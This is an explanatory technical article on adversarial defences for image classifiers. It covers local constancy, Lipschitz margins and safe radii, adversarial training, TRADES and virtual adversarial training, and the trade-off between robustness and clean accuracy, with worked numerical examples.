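# Locally constant predictions as a goal of adversarial defence: smoothness, class clusters and the cost in clean accuracy

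## What a locally constant prediction is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Its prediction is locally constant around an input if it is the same for every input within some small distance of that one. Neural networks that classify images often lack this property. An attacker can change a network's answer from "cat" to "dog" by altering the photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice. Most defences try to keep the network's output constant near each training image. They usually reduce accuracy on unmodified images somewhat, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is avoidable.

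### From class scores to adversarial training

The input x to a neural network is a list of numbers, such as the three brightness values for each pixel of a colour image. Layers of arithmetic turn this list into further lists, called internal features, and the last layer turns the final features into one score per class. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score and the label changes from one to the other.

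Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside its layers, to lower a loss, which measures how bad an output is given the true class y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the systematic study of the weakness to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio (a co-author of the tutorial) and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by adding a calculated disturbance to its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes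 such examples as "only slightly different from correctly classified examples", yet the model misclassifies them.

A test needs a numerical definition of "slightly". The standard one uses a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε of x. The ball's shape depends on the distance measure. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

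*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the common ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move all 3,072 values in a picture by up to 8 steps each, about 3% of their range. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can move one value a lot or many values a little. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. This allows the attacker to move one value by 14% of its range, or all 3,072 by about a quarter of one percent each, which is less than a single step in the file.

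Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly at every point of their perturbation ball. Since each input belongs to its own ball, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, so researchers usually report accuracy under the strongest attack they have tried. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

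Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, δ for the change to the input, and E for the average over pairs of input x and true class y. For each x, the attack finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst losses. If the worst loss is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network. In practice, the attack is only approximate. The usual method takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Brau and colleagues point out that training then minimises something below the true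 worst case and comes with no guarantee. Textbooks add that the procedure encourages a network to be locally constant near its training data, but this does not specify what is constant.

### Constant labels, constant probabilities, constant features

A network's prediction could be locally constant in its label, its class probabilities or its internal features, depending on which of these we require to stay the same within a ball around the input. Even in one dimension, one of them can stay constant while another changes.

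Take a classifier that reads a single number x between 0 and 1 and gives the class "cat" the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.4)))

The graph is an S-shaped curve, close to 0 on the left and close to 1 on the right. It crosses one half at x = 0.4, so the decision boundary lies there. A ball of radius 0.08 around x = 0.5 runs from 0.42 to 0.58, entirely to the right of the boundary, so the predicted label is "cat" throughout. But the probability of "cat" rises from 60% to 97% across the ball. If "cat" is the true class, the loss is 0.13 at the centre and 0.51 at the left edge. Adversarial training would still have a loss to reduce here, although no attack within the ball can change the label.

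Checking only whether the label changes can also mean accepting a large change in a network's output and rejecting a small one. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) imagine a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. One small alteration to the image raises that probability to 91%, and the label stays the same. Another lowers it to 49%, and the label changes to 9.

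They also measured the gap in trained networks, using an exact solver to check 200 test images from a dataset of clothing pictures with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. One small network, which they had trained to limit how fast its outputs change, kept those outputs within a tolerance of 10 (on a scale from −100 to 100) for every image. That tolerance was loose enough for the top two classes to change places, so the correct class stayed on top throughout the ball for only 34% of the images. Errors on unmodified images explain at most a small part of the shortfall, since a wider network trained in the same way classified 87% of unmodified test images correctly.

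A network computes its scores from its internal features and its probabilities from its scores, so if the features are exactly constant in a ball, the probabilities and the label must be constant too. But the probabilities can also stay constant when the features change, because later layers can discard even a large change. "Locally constant" is therefore a much stronger claim about features than about labels, and evidence that the label is constant does not show that the features are.

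### Slope, margin and safe radius

A trained network's probabilities or features are rarely exactly constant, so researchers measure how close they come. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit change of input within a neighbourhood of x, and a value of zero means the output is constant there.

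These definitions suit scores, probabilities and features, but not labels, which jump at the decision boundary however small the step across it. Brau and colleagues conclude that no classifier with more than one label is Lipschitz in the strict sense. When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

The S-shaped curve shows how far local and global constants can differ. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the standard curve of this kind has a maximum slope of 1/4. The factor of 20 in the example raises the maximum to 5, which the curve reaches at the boundary. In a ball of radius 0.08 around x = 0.9, the slope stays below 0.005, less than a thousandth of that maximum. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argue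 for local constants for this reason. Their ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes. A global constant would reflect only the sharp changes, where there may be hardly any data.

Given the margin, a bound on slope guarantees that the label stays constant within some distance of the input. In this literature, "margin" can mean either the distance from an input to the decision boundary or the lead of the top class's score over the next. Here it means the lead, written m. The label cannot change until the lead reaches zero, so if the lead shrinks by at most K per unit of distance, any change to the input smaller than m / K leaves the label unchanged. Hein and Andriushchenko prove a local version, in which the bound K need only hold within some radius R of the input. The guarantee then extends no further than R, even if m / K is larger.

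Authors divide by different constants because they bound different things. Suppose the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm. The top score can fall while its rival rises, and the lead can then shrink by up to √2 × L per unit of distance. The safe radius is

r = m / (√2 × L)

Luo and colleagues give the general rule, which replaces √2 with 2 under the ℓ∞ norm. Prach and Lampert build their networks so that L is 1, so guaranteeing a label within their radius of 0.14 requires a lead of more than √2 × 0.14, or about 0.20. An image with a top score of 1.3 and a runner-up score of 0.8 has a lead of 0.5 and a safe radius of 0.35, so its label is guaranteed. With a lead of 0.1, the safe radius would be 0.07, and the label would not be guaranteed within 0.14.

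Hein and Andriushchenko's bound can fail to guarantee a prediction even when no adversarial example exists. The bound is exact for classifiers whose scores are linear in the input. The probability curve above, for example, comes from a linear score, 20(x − 0.4). At x = 0.5 the lead is 2 and the slope is 20, so the guaranteed radius is 0.1, which is the distance to the boundary. In a deep network, the steepest slope in the neighbourhood may lie in a direction that does not lead to the boundary, and the guaranteed radius is then smaller than the true one, sometimes much smaller.

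### Constant and wrong

This arithmetic does not use the true class, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog with a wide lead still has a large safe radius at that input. Yang and colleagues call a classifier "robust" at an input if it gives the same answer throughout the ball, and "astute" if that answer is also correct. In these terms, robust accuracy measures astuteness. Some researchers pursue constancy by itself. In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) aim to learn a function that varies little around natural inputs, even those the network misclassifies.

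If local constancy is the only goal, a classifier can meet it by always answering "cat" with the same probabilities. Every slope is then zero, and no attacker can change the output. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, observe that such a classifier is completely consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes, or 10% with ten equally common classes.

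A useless classifier that always gives the same answer can even have higher robust accuracy than one with perfect clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes has a clean accuracy of 100% but a robust accuracy of 0%, because every point lies within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both measures. The example is contrived. The stripes violate what Yang and colleagues call r-separation, the condition that inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart, for any r as large as ε. Whether photographs resemble the stripes has to be tested on photographs.

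A useful classifier cannot be constant around every possible input. Zhang and Sun explain that if any input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than ε, and the label never changes within ε of any point on the way, then the label is the same everywhere. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point geometrically by noting that a strip must separate any two regions with different labels. Adversarial training aims for constancy only around the training points, so the boundary can run through the gaps between them. Casadio and colleagues warn that even this makes sense only where the ball around a point contains no decision boundary, since some inputs are ambiguous and a small change to them ought to change the answer.

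## How adversarial training flattens a model around its training points

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in each perturbation ball. Its objective has no term for slope or for the difference between a network's outputs at two inputs. The effect on slope is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the highest loss has an exact formula.

### Many small changes, one large shift

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The sign of the resulting score, w·x + b, decides the label. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute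 values.

Suppose there are 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The ℓ1 norm is 10, so the attacker can shift the score by 1.0. If the attacker changed each value up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.1 × 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.03. With 4,000 such weights, the worst-case shift would quadruple to 4.0, but the typical random shift would only double to about 0.06. An attacker can therefore shift the score a lot when the input has many values, even when random noise of the same size barely changes it.

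Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 against the view that adversarial examples came from extreme non-linearity. Engineers build networks largely from linear parts because these are easy to train, so the same arithmetic ought to work on a network. Their fast gradient sign method tests this with a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each input value, and moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

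δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested its attack on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with ε, the size of the change to each pixel, set to 0.25. A linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training such a network on images with random noise of the same size barely helped. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

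*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption behind the argument. The networks it examined consist of many linear regions joined together, and an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions. The networks were also more non-linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The paper counts this as a refutation of the linear explanation, and it does rule out the idea that a network is simply linear across the ball. But the attack only requires the loss to be higher after the step, even if it doesn't rise at a steady rate. The adding-up argument can therefore still explain why a single step so often works, although a linear estimate may be badly wrong about how far the loss rises.

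### The exact adversarial loss of a linear classifier

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability with the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the classes are y = +1 and y = −1, its cross-entropy loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) means ln(1 + e^z). This loss rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The attacker can lower that quantity by at most ε‖w‖₁, by choosing δ = −εy · sign(w). The highest loss in the ball is therefore exactly

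softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

In the 2014 paper's version of this formula, y also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term, which would reward large weights whenever y is −1. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the form that holds for both classes.

The formula resembles weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. An ℓ1 weight penalty has the same strength however good the predictions are, but in the adversarial loss the norm sits inside the softplus, which levels off towards zero when its argument is very negative. If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 for an input with y(w·x + b) = 2. For an input with y(w·x + b) = 6, the loss rises only from 0.002 to 0.007, so the norm is hardly penalised.

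Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on the digits, but an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that the adversarial penalty fades only if the model can become confident, so a model that already fits its training data poorly will fit it even worse with adversarial training.

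A penalty on ‖w‖₁ does not always make the score flatter. Suppose one training input is at x = 1 with label +1, another is at x = −1 with label −1, and the model has a single non-negative weight w and no constant. Both inputs then have the adversarial loss softplus(−(1 − ε)w). If ε is 0.5, the balls of radius ε around the two inputs do not touch, and the loss keeps falling as w grows, so training keeps making the score steeper. If ε is 1.5, the balls overlap and any non-zero weight gives a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. The best choice is then w = 0, which gives every input a probability of 50%.

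Liu and colleagues prove that this collapse is general for linear models with three or more classes, because weights of zero minimise the adversarial loss once ε is large enough. The proof does not apply to deep networks, but some of the networks they trained with a large ε also became constant classifiers.

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so if it is flat around one training point, it is flat everywhere and the model's output does not depend on its input. However, even a steep linear score can give the same label throughout a ball around a training point.

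### Why a neural network can be flat in some places

The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016, section 7.13) describes adversarial training as "explicitly introducing a local constancy prior into supervised neural nets". A prior here is a preference for some functions over others that does not come from the training data, and this one favours locally constant functions. The book explains that logistic regression cannot satisfy this prior because it has to be linear, but neural networks can represent functions ranging from nearly linear to nearly locally constant.

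Two hidden units are enough to show the difference. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Combine two of them as

f(x) = 5 · max(0, x − 0.4) − 5 · max(0, x − 0.6)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.6 and stays there. It gives different outputs for the training inputs at 0.2 and 0.8, yet it is constant within 0.2 of each. A straight line through the same two points would have a slope of about 1.7 everywhere, whereas this function has a slope of 5 between 0.4 and 0.6 and zero elsewhere.

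In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues appealed to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. They added that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the function we want. In one experiment that fits the theory well, they applied the perturbations to the last hidden layer, which is followed only by a linear layer and softmax, and the network underfitted as a linear model would.

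Their other experiments gave adversarial training its early reputation for improving accuracy on unmodified inputs. They trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss at the one-step adversarial example. This lowered a maxout network's error rate on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network's error rate was 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training. These gains amount to 10 and 36 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it got one wrong.

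In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) also saw small gains. They described the method as robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that hold up under the worst allowed error in the data. They trained on the perturbed inputs alone. Accuracy on clean digits rose from 99.09% to 99.33%, and on CIFAR-10 from 90.79% to 91.36%.

Those gains came from training against a one-step attack. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that training against a 40-step attack lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.1, about three times the usual one for that dataset.

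### The slope penalty inside the inner maximum

A deep network has no exact formula for the highest loss in a ball, but we can approximate it when ε is small. To first order,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x)

The gradient now plays the part that the weights played in the linear model. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best δ is again ε times the sign of each slope, and the highest loss is about

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

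If the attacker's limit is on another norm, ℓp, the same step gives the dual norm of the gradient, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, point out that the ordinary loss puts the decision boundary in the right place and the gradient term smooths the function around the data. They add that an ℓ∞ attacker causes the strongest smoothing, since the ℓ1 norm of a gradient is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm. If all 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 picture have the same size, the ℓ1 norm is about 55 times the ℓ2 norm.

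Other work also interprets adversarial training as a penalty on the model's slope. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) shows that it is equivalent to total variation regularisation, which penalises the average size of the slope. *Deep Learning* compares it with double backpropagation, a 1992 method that penalises a network's derivatives at the training points. Adversarial training differs in using inputs a finite distance from each point.

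The earlier probability curve shows how much that distance matters. Its score is 20(x − 0.4), and we consider a training input at x = 0.5 with a ball of radius 0.08. The loss at the centre is 0.13 and its slope has size 2.4, so the first-order estimate of the highest loss is 0.13 + 0.08 × 2.4, or 0.32. The true value, at the left edge, is 0.51, because the loss gets steeper towards the boundary. Adding the second-order term, which accounts for curvature at the centre, raises the estimate to 0.45, and higher-order terms account for the remaining gap. Lowering the true maximum therefore penalises curvature as well as slope, since a loss that is flat at the training point but bends sharply upwards nearby still has a high maximum within the ball.

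### Multi-step adversarial training

An attack that takes one step from the training point uses only the gradient of the loss at that point. To follow the loss as its slope changes, Mądry and colleagues take many small steps within a region around the point, such as an ℓ∞ ball, and recompute the gradient after each step.

1. Take a small batch of training images, and give each one a random starting change inside its ball.
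2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss at the final image, using the original image's label.
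7. Move on to the next batch and attack the updated network afresh.

For CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and α to 0.01 and took 40 steps. A pixel value of 0.95 could end up anywhere between 0.85 and 1. Twenty steps are enough to cross the ball, so the attack can reverse a change that began in the wrong direction. Each batch needs 40 gradients for the attack and one for the update, roughly 41 times the computation of ordinary training. The single step of Shaham and colleagues only doubles the computation.

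When this procedure succeeds, the highest loss in a ball limits how much the output can vary, without any approximation. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the highest loss in a ball is 0.05, the loss lies between 0 and 0.05 throughout, and the probability of the true class stays between 95% and 100%. This holds however curved the network is and however large the ball. Wu, Xia and Wang, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, call this effect a flattening of the "input loss landscape". That term is more precise than "flat network", because the internal features may still vary.

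This bound gets tighter as the highest loss in the ball falls. If that loss is still 1.0 at the end of training, the probability of the true class could vary between 37% and 100% within the ball. The objective pushes down the highest loss but does not directly reward equal outputs, unlike TRADES and virtual adversarial training, which penalise the difference between the outputs at two points. The bound also applies only to training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Bhusal and colleagues, the adversarially trained network classified 80.5% of unmodified test images correctly but only 54.3% under attack, so about a quarter of the test images were classified correctly at the centre of the ball but incorrectly somewhere else in it.

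### Flat only along the attacked direction

The bound also assumes that the attack finds the highest loss, and a one-step attack can miss it by a wide margin. Consider an image with two pixels, whose loss near a training point is

L = 0.10 + 0.01(δ₁/ε) + 2(δ₂/ε)²

At the training point, the slope of the loss with respect to the second pixel is zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore changes only the first pixel and reaches a loss of 0.11, which corresponds to a probability of 90% for the true class. If the attacker changes both pixels by ε, the loss is 2.11 and the probability falls to 12%. A multi-step attack would find this point because its random start almost always shifts the second pixel slightly, to where the slope is no longer zero, and the following steps increase the loss until they reach the edge of the ball.

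One-step training can correct almost nothing in such a function. The network can even drift towards one during training, because bending the loss so that the gradient at the training point leads somewhere harmless lowers the training loss just as well as flattening the whole ball. Researchers call the result catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse to nearly zero within a few passes over the data, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. The fall from 89.4% to 17.9% error in the 2014 experiments is not evidence against this, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

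Attackers soon exploited the weakness. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant of the fast gradient sign method that adds a random element to defeat adversarially trained networks.

One-step training is still attractive because it takes much less computation, and Helland and VanHoudnos note that it can be an effective defence after minor changes to the algorithm. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) instead reduces curvature by adding a term that makes the loss more nearly linear, though not necessarily flat, near each training point. The gradient at that point then better predicts the loss in the rest of the ball, so the attack needs fewer steps. Training ran five times as fast as regular adversarial training.

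### Steep scores with constant probabilities

Even with a perfect attack, adversarial training can leave the scores steep. In a two-class model, the slope of the loss is the slope of the score multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. As p approaches 1, this factor approaches zero, so the loss can be nearly flat even where the score is steep.

Replacing the factor of 20 in the earlier probability curve with 200 makes the score ten times as steep and leaves the decision boundary at x = 0.4. Across the ball from 0.42 to 0.58, the probability of the true class now stays above 98%, and the highest loss drops from 0.51 to 0.02. Adversarial training would therefore push the model towards the steeper curve. The label is only as safe as it was before, because the distance to the boundary has not changed. The loss fell only because the lead and the slope of the score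 both grew tenfold.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect inside their networks. When they perturbed the hidden layers by a fixed amount, units without an upper limit on their output came to produce values so large that the perturbation was negligible in comparison. They concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input, whose scale the network cannot change.

Saturated probabilities can also make a vulnerable network look robust. In the steeper curve, 1 − p at x = 0.5 is about two billionths, so standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. If we widen the ball to a radius of 0.12, it crosses the boundary and contains adversarial examples, but an attack that starts at x = 0.5 and follows the gradient of the loss never moves. An attack that follows the score instead would find these examples at once.

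Defensive distillation, an early defence, had this problem. It trains a second network to reproduce a first network's probabilities, with both networks' scores divided by a number called the temperature to make the probabilities less extreme. When the second network is used, its scores are no longer divided, so the gaps between them grow by that factor and its probabilities saturate. Helland and VanHoudnos class distillation as a smoothing method but do not count it as a real defence because stronger attacks defeat it.

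### Constant predictions with unstable gradients

A nearly constant output can still have a gradient that changes greatly from one input to the next. For example, if a score ripples up and down by 0.001 and repeats every 0.001 units of input, its slope swings between about +6 and −6, but no label or probability changes noticeably.

This matters to people who use gradients to explain a network's decisions. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the score of the predicted class, and the simplest kind is the gradient drawn as a picture. Bhusal and colleagues observe that adversarial training enforces consistent predictions in a ball around each training point but does not guarantee a smooth gradient there. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 1,000 test images from each of three datasets. They measured instability by taking nearby inputs with the same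 predicted label and dividing the relative change in the saliency map by the change in the scores. For gradient maps, adversarial training raised instability from 11.03 to 13.12 on clothing pictures, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Blurring the features in an early layer during adversarial training lowered the figures to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, still slightly above the ordinary networks.

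The increases are weaker evidence of rough gradients than they appear, because the measure divides by the change in scores. If adversarial training flattens the scores, the ratio can rise even when the maps change no more than before. When the same researchers added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, the adversarially trained networks had more stable maps on all three datasets.

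## Penalties and constraints that impose smoothness directly

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss around each training image, and the predictions there become more constant as a side effect. Other methods aim for constancy directly. Some penalise steep slopes or differences between the network's outputs at nearby inputs. Others limit how fast the outputs can change, either by restricting every layer or by averaging a classifier's predictions over random noise, and only these limits come with a guarantee.

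### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, set out to reduce overfitting rather than to stop attackers. Their method penalises the largest change in a network's class probabilities within an ℓ2 ball around each training input:

L(x, y) + λ · max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities at x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero only if they are identical.

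On the earlier S-shaped "cat" curve, with the same ball around x = 0.5, the probability is 88% at the centre, 60% at the left edge and 97% at the right. The divergence from the centre is 0.20 at the left edge and 0.09 at the right, so the penalty is 0.20. The penalty would be the same if the true class were "dog", because the label y appears only in the ordinary loss. Training can therefore apply it to unlabelled images.

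Finding the worst point takes more than a gradient step from x. The divergence is zero at x, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero too and the gradient gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. Close to x, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is the one in which this function curves most, and a procedure called power iteration finds it:

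1. Pick a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance ξ from x along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and make it the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then set r = εd.

The gradient in step 2 is approximately ξHd, so each round stretches d most along the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose an image has two pixels and the divergence curves ten times as much along the first as along the second. A starting direction of (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0.995, 0.10) after one round. One round was also enough in the experiments. With one round, computing the penalty takes at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

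The shortcut approximates the divergence with a quadratic function, which has the same value at r and −r. In the "cat" example, it therefore puts the divergence at 0.13 on both edges, although the true values are 0.20 and 0.09. The random start determines which edge the method penalises, so it may miss the edge where the divergence is larger.

Miyato and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets, each with only 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Virtual and ordinary adversarial training had much lower test errors than the alternatives, which included dropout and a penalty on the size of the weights. A version that moved each input in a random direction produced a convincing boundary on one dataset but not on the other. Miyato and colleagues warn that a smooth model does not necessarily have a good boundary. The other methods could also reach a high smoothness score by flattening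 the model everywhere, but this reduced accuracy. At the start of training, the network scored almost perfectly on smoothness because it gave nearly the same probabilities to every input.

The penalty also has the same weakness as adversarial training. Making the "cat" curve ten times as steep lowers the penalty from 0.20 to 0.02 without moving the decision boundary.

### TRADES: separate terms for accuracy and constancy

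Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES as a defence against attacks. They start by splitting robust error, the share of inputs for which some point in the ball gets the wrong label. An input can count towards it in two ways. The network may already mislabel the unmodified input, which adds to the natural error. Otherwise it labels the input correctly but mislabels another point in the ball, so the decision boundary must pass through the ball. This adds to the boundary error. No input can do both, so

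robust error = natural error + boundary error

Training cannot lower the boundary error directly, because it is a count and has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace it with something larger that does have one. They first drop the condition that the network labels the centre correctly. This can only raise the count, and it removes the true label, since all that matters now is whether the predicted label changes within the ball. They then replace this yes-or-no test with a smooth measure of the difference between two predictions. The resulting objective is

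min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's prediction at x. The first term pulls the prediction at the unmodified image towards the true class. The second pulls the prediction at the worst nearby point towards the prediction at the image itself. The original paper writes 1/λ for the weight β. Implementations usually measure the second term with the KL divergence, so it is zero when the two predictions agree.

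For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that an expression of this form is an upper bound on the gap between the robust error and the lowest possible natural error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution of data. The version for more classes is a heuristic extension, and the search for the worst point is approximate, so a trained network has no guarantee.

The TRADES penalty resembles that of virtual adversarial training, but TRADES searches more thoroughly for the worst point. It shifts the image by a tiny random amount, because the penalty has zero slope at the original image, and then takes ten gradient steps within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031. When updating the network, virtual adversarial training treats the prediction at x as a fixed target, whereas TRADES lets the predictions at x and at the worst point move towards each other.

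The search for an adversarial perturbation greatly affects robustness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with an older penalty, which compares the prediction at an image with the prediction at a copy with random noise added. That network had a clean accuracy of 94.6% but a robust accuracy of only 0.15% under a 20-step attack. TRADES with β = 6 reached 56.6% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 84.9%.

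### What raising β does

A larger β penalises differences between nearby predictions more heavily, relative to errors on the unmodified image. Raising β from 1 to 6 increased the TRADES network's natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% but cut its boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%, so robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points.

As β grows, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network with a range of β values. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. In the example of alternating stripes, where every point lies close to the other class,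 a β near zero leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large β leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

Plain adversarial training has no such weight, and it pulls the predictions at every point of the ball towards the label. The two objectives can therefore rank networks differently. Suppose network A gives the true class a probability of 60% throughout the ball, while network B gives it 97% at the centre and 70% at the worst point. The adversarial loss is 0.51 for A and 0.36 for B, so B ranks higher under plain adversarial training. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.51 for A and 1.51 for B, so A ranks higher under TRADES, although B gives the true class a higher probability at every point. The ranking switches at a β of about 2. With a high β, TRADES rewards constant predictions even at the expense of confidence in the true class.

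The TRADES penalty also applies to images that the network gets wrong. If the network labels a cat as a dog, the penalty pulls nearby predictions towards "dog", and only the classification loss works against the mistake.

### Penalties on slope and curvature

Comparing two predictions requires a search for the second point. A cheaper option is to penalise the slope at the training image itself. An input-gradient penalty adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss:

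L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

A Jacobian penalty uses the slopes of the class scores instead of the slope of the loss. The Jacobian is a table with one row per class and one column per input value, so it has 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these entries. It needs no label, and it doesn't shrink as the network grows confident. At x = 0.5 on the steep "cat" curve, the slope of the loss is less than a millionth, but the slope of the score is still 200. A Jacobian penalty would therefore discourage the steep scores that adversarial training leaves in place.

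Both penalties depend only on the slope at a single point. In the earlier two-pixel example, extrapolating from the slope at the training image gives a maximum loss of just 0.11, up from 0.10, but the loss at a corner of the ball is 2.11. A penalty on the gradient would barely change this function.

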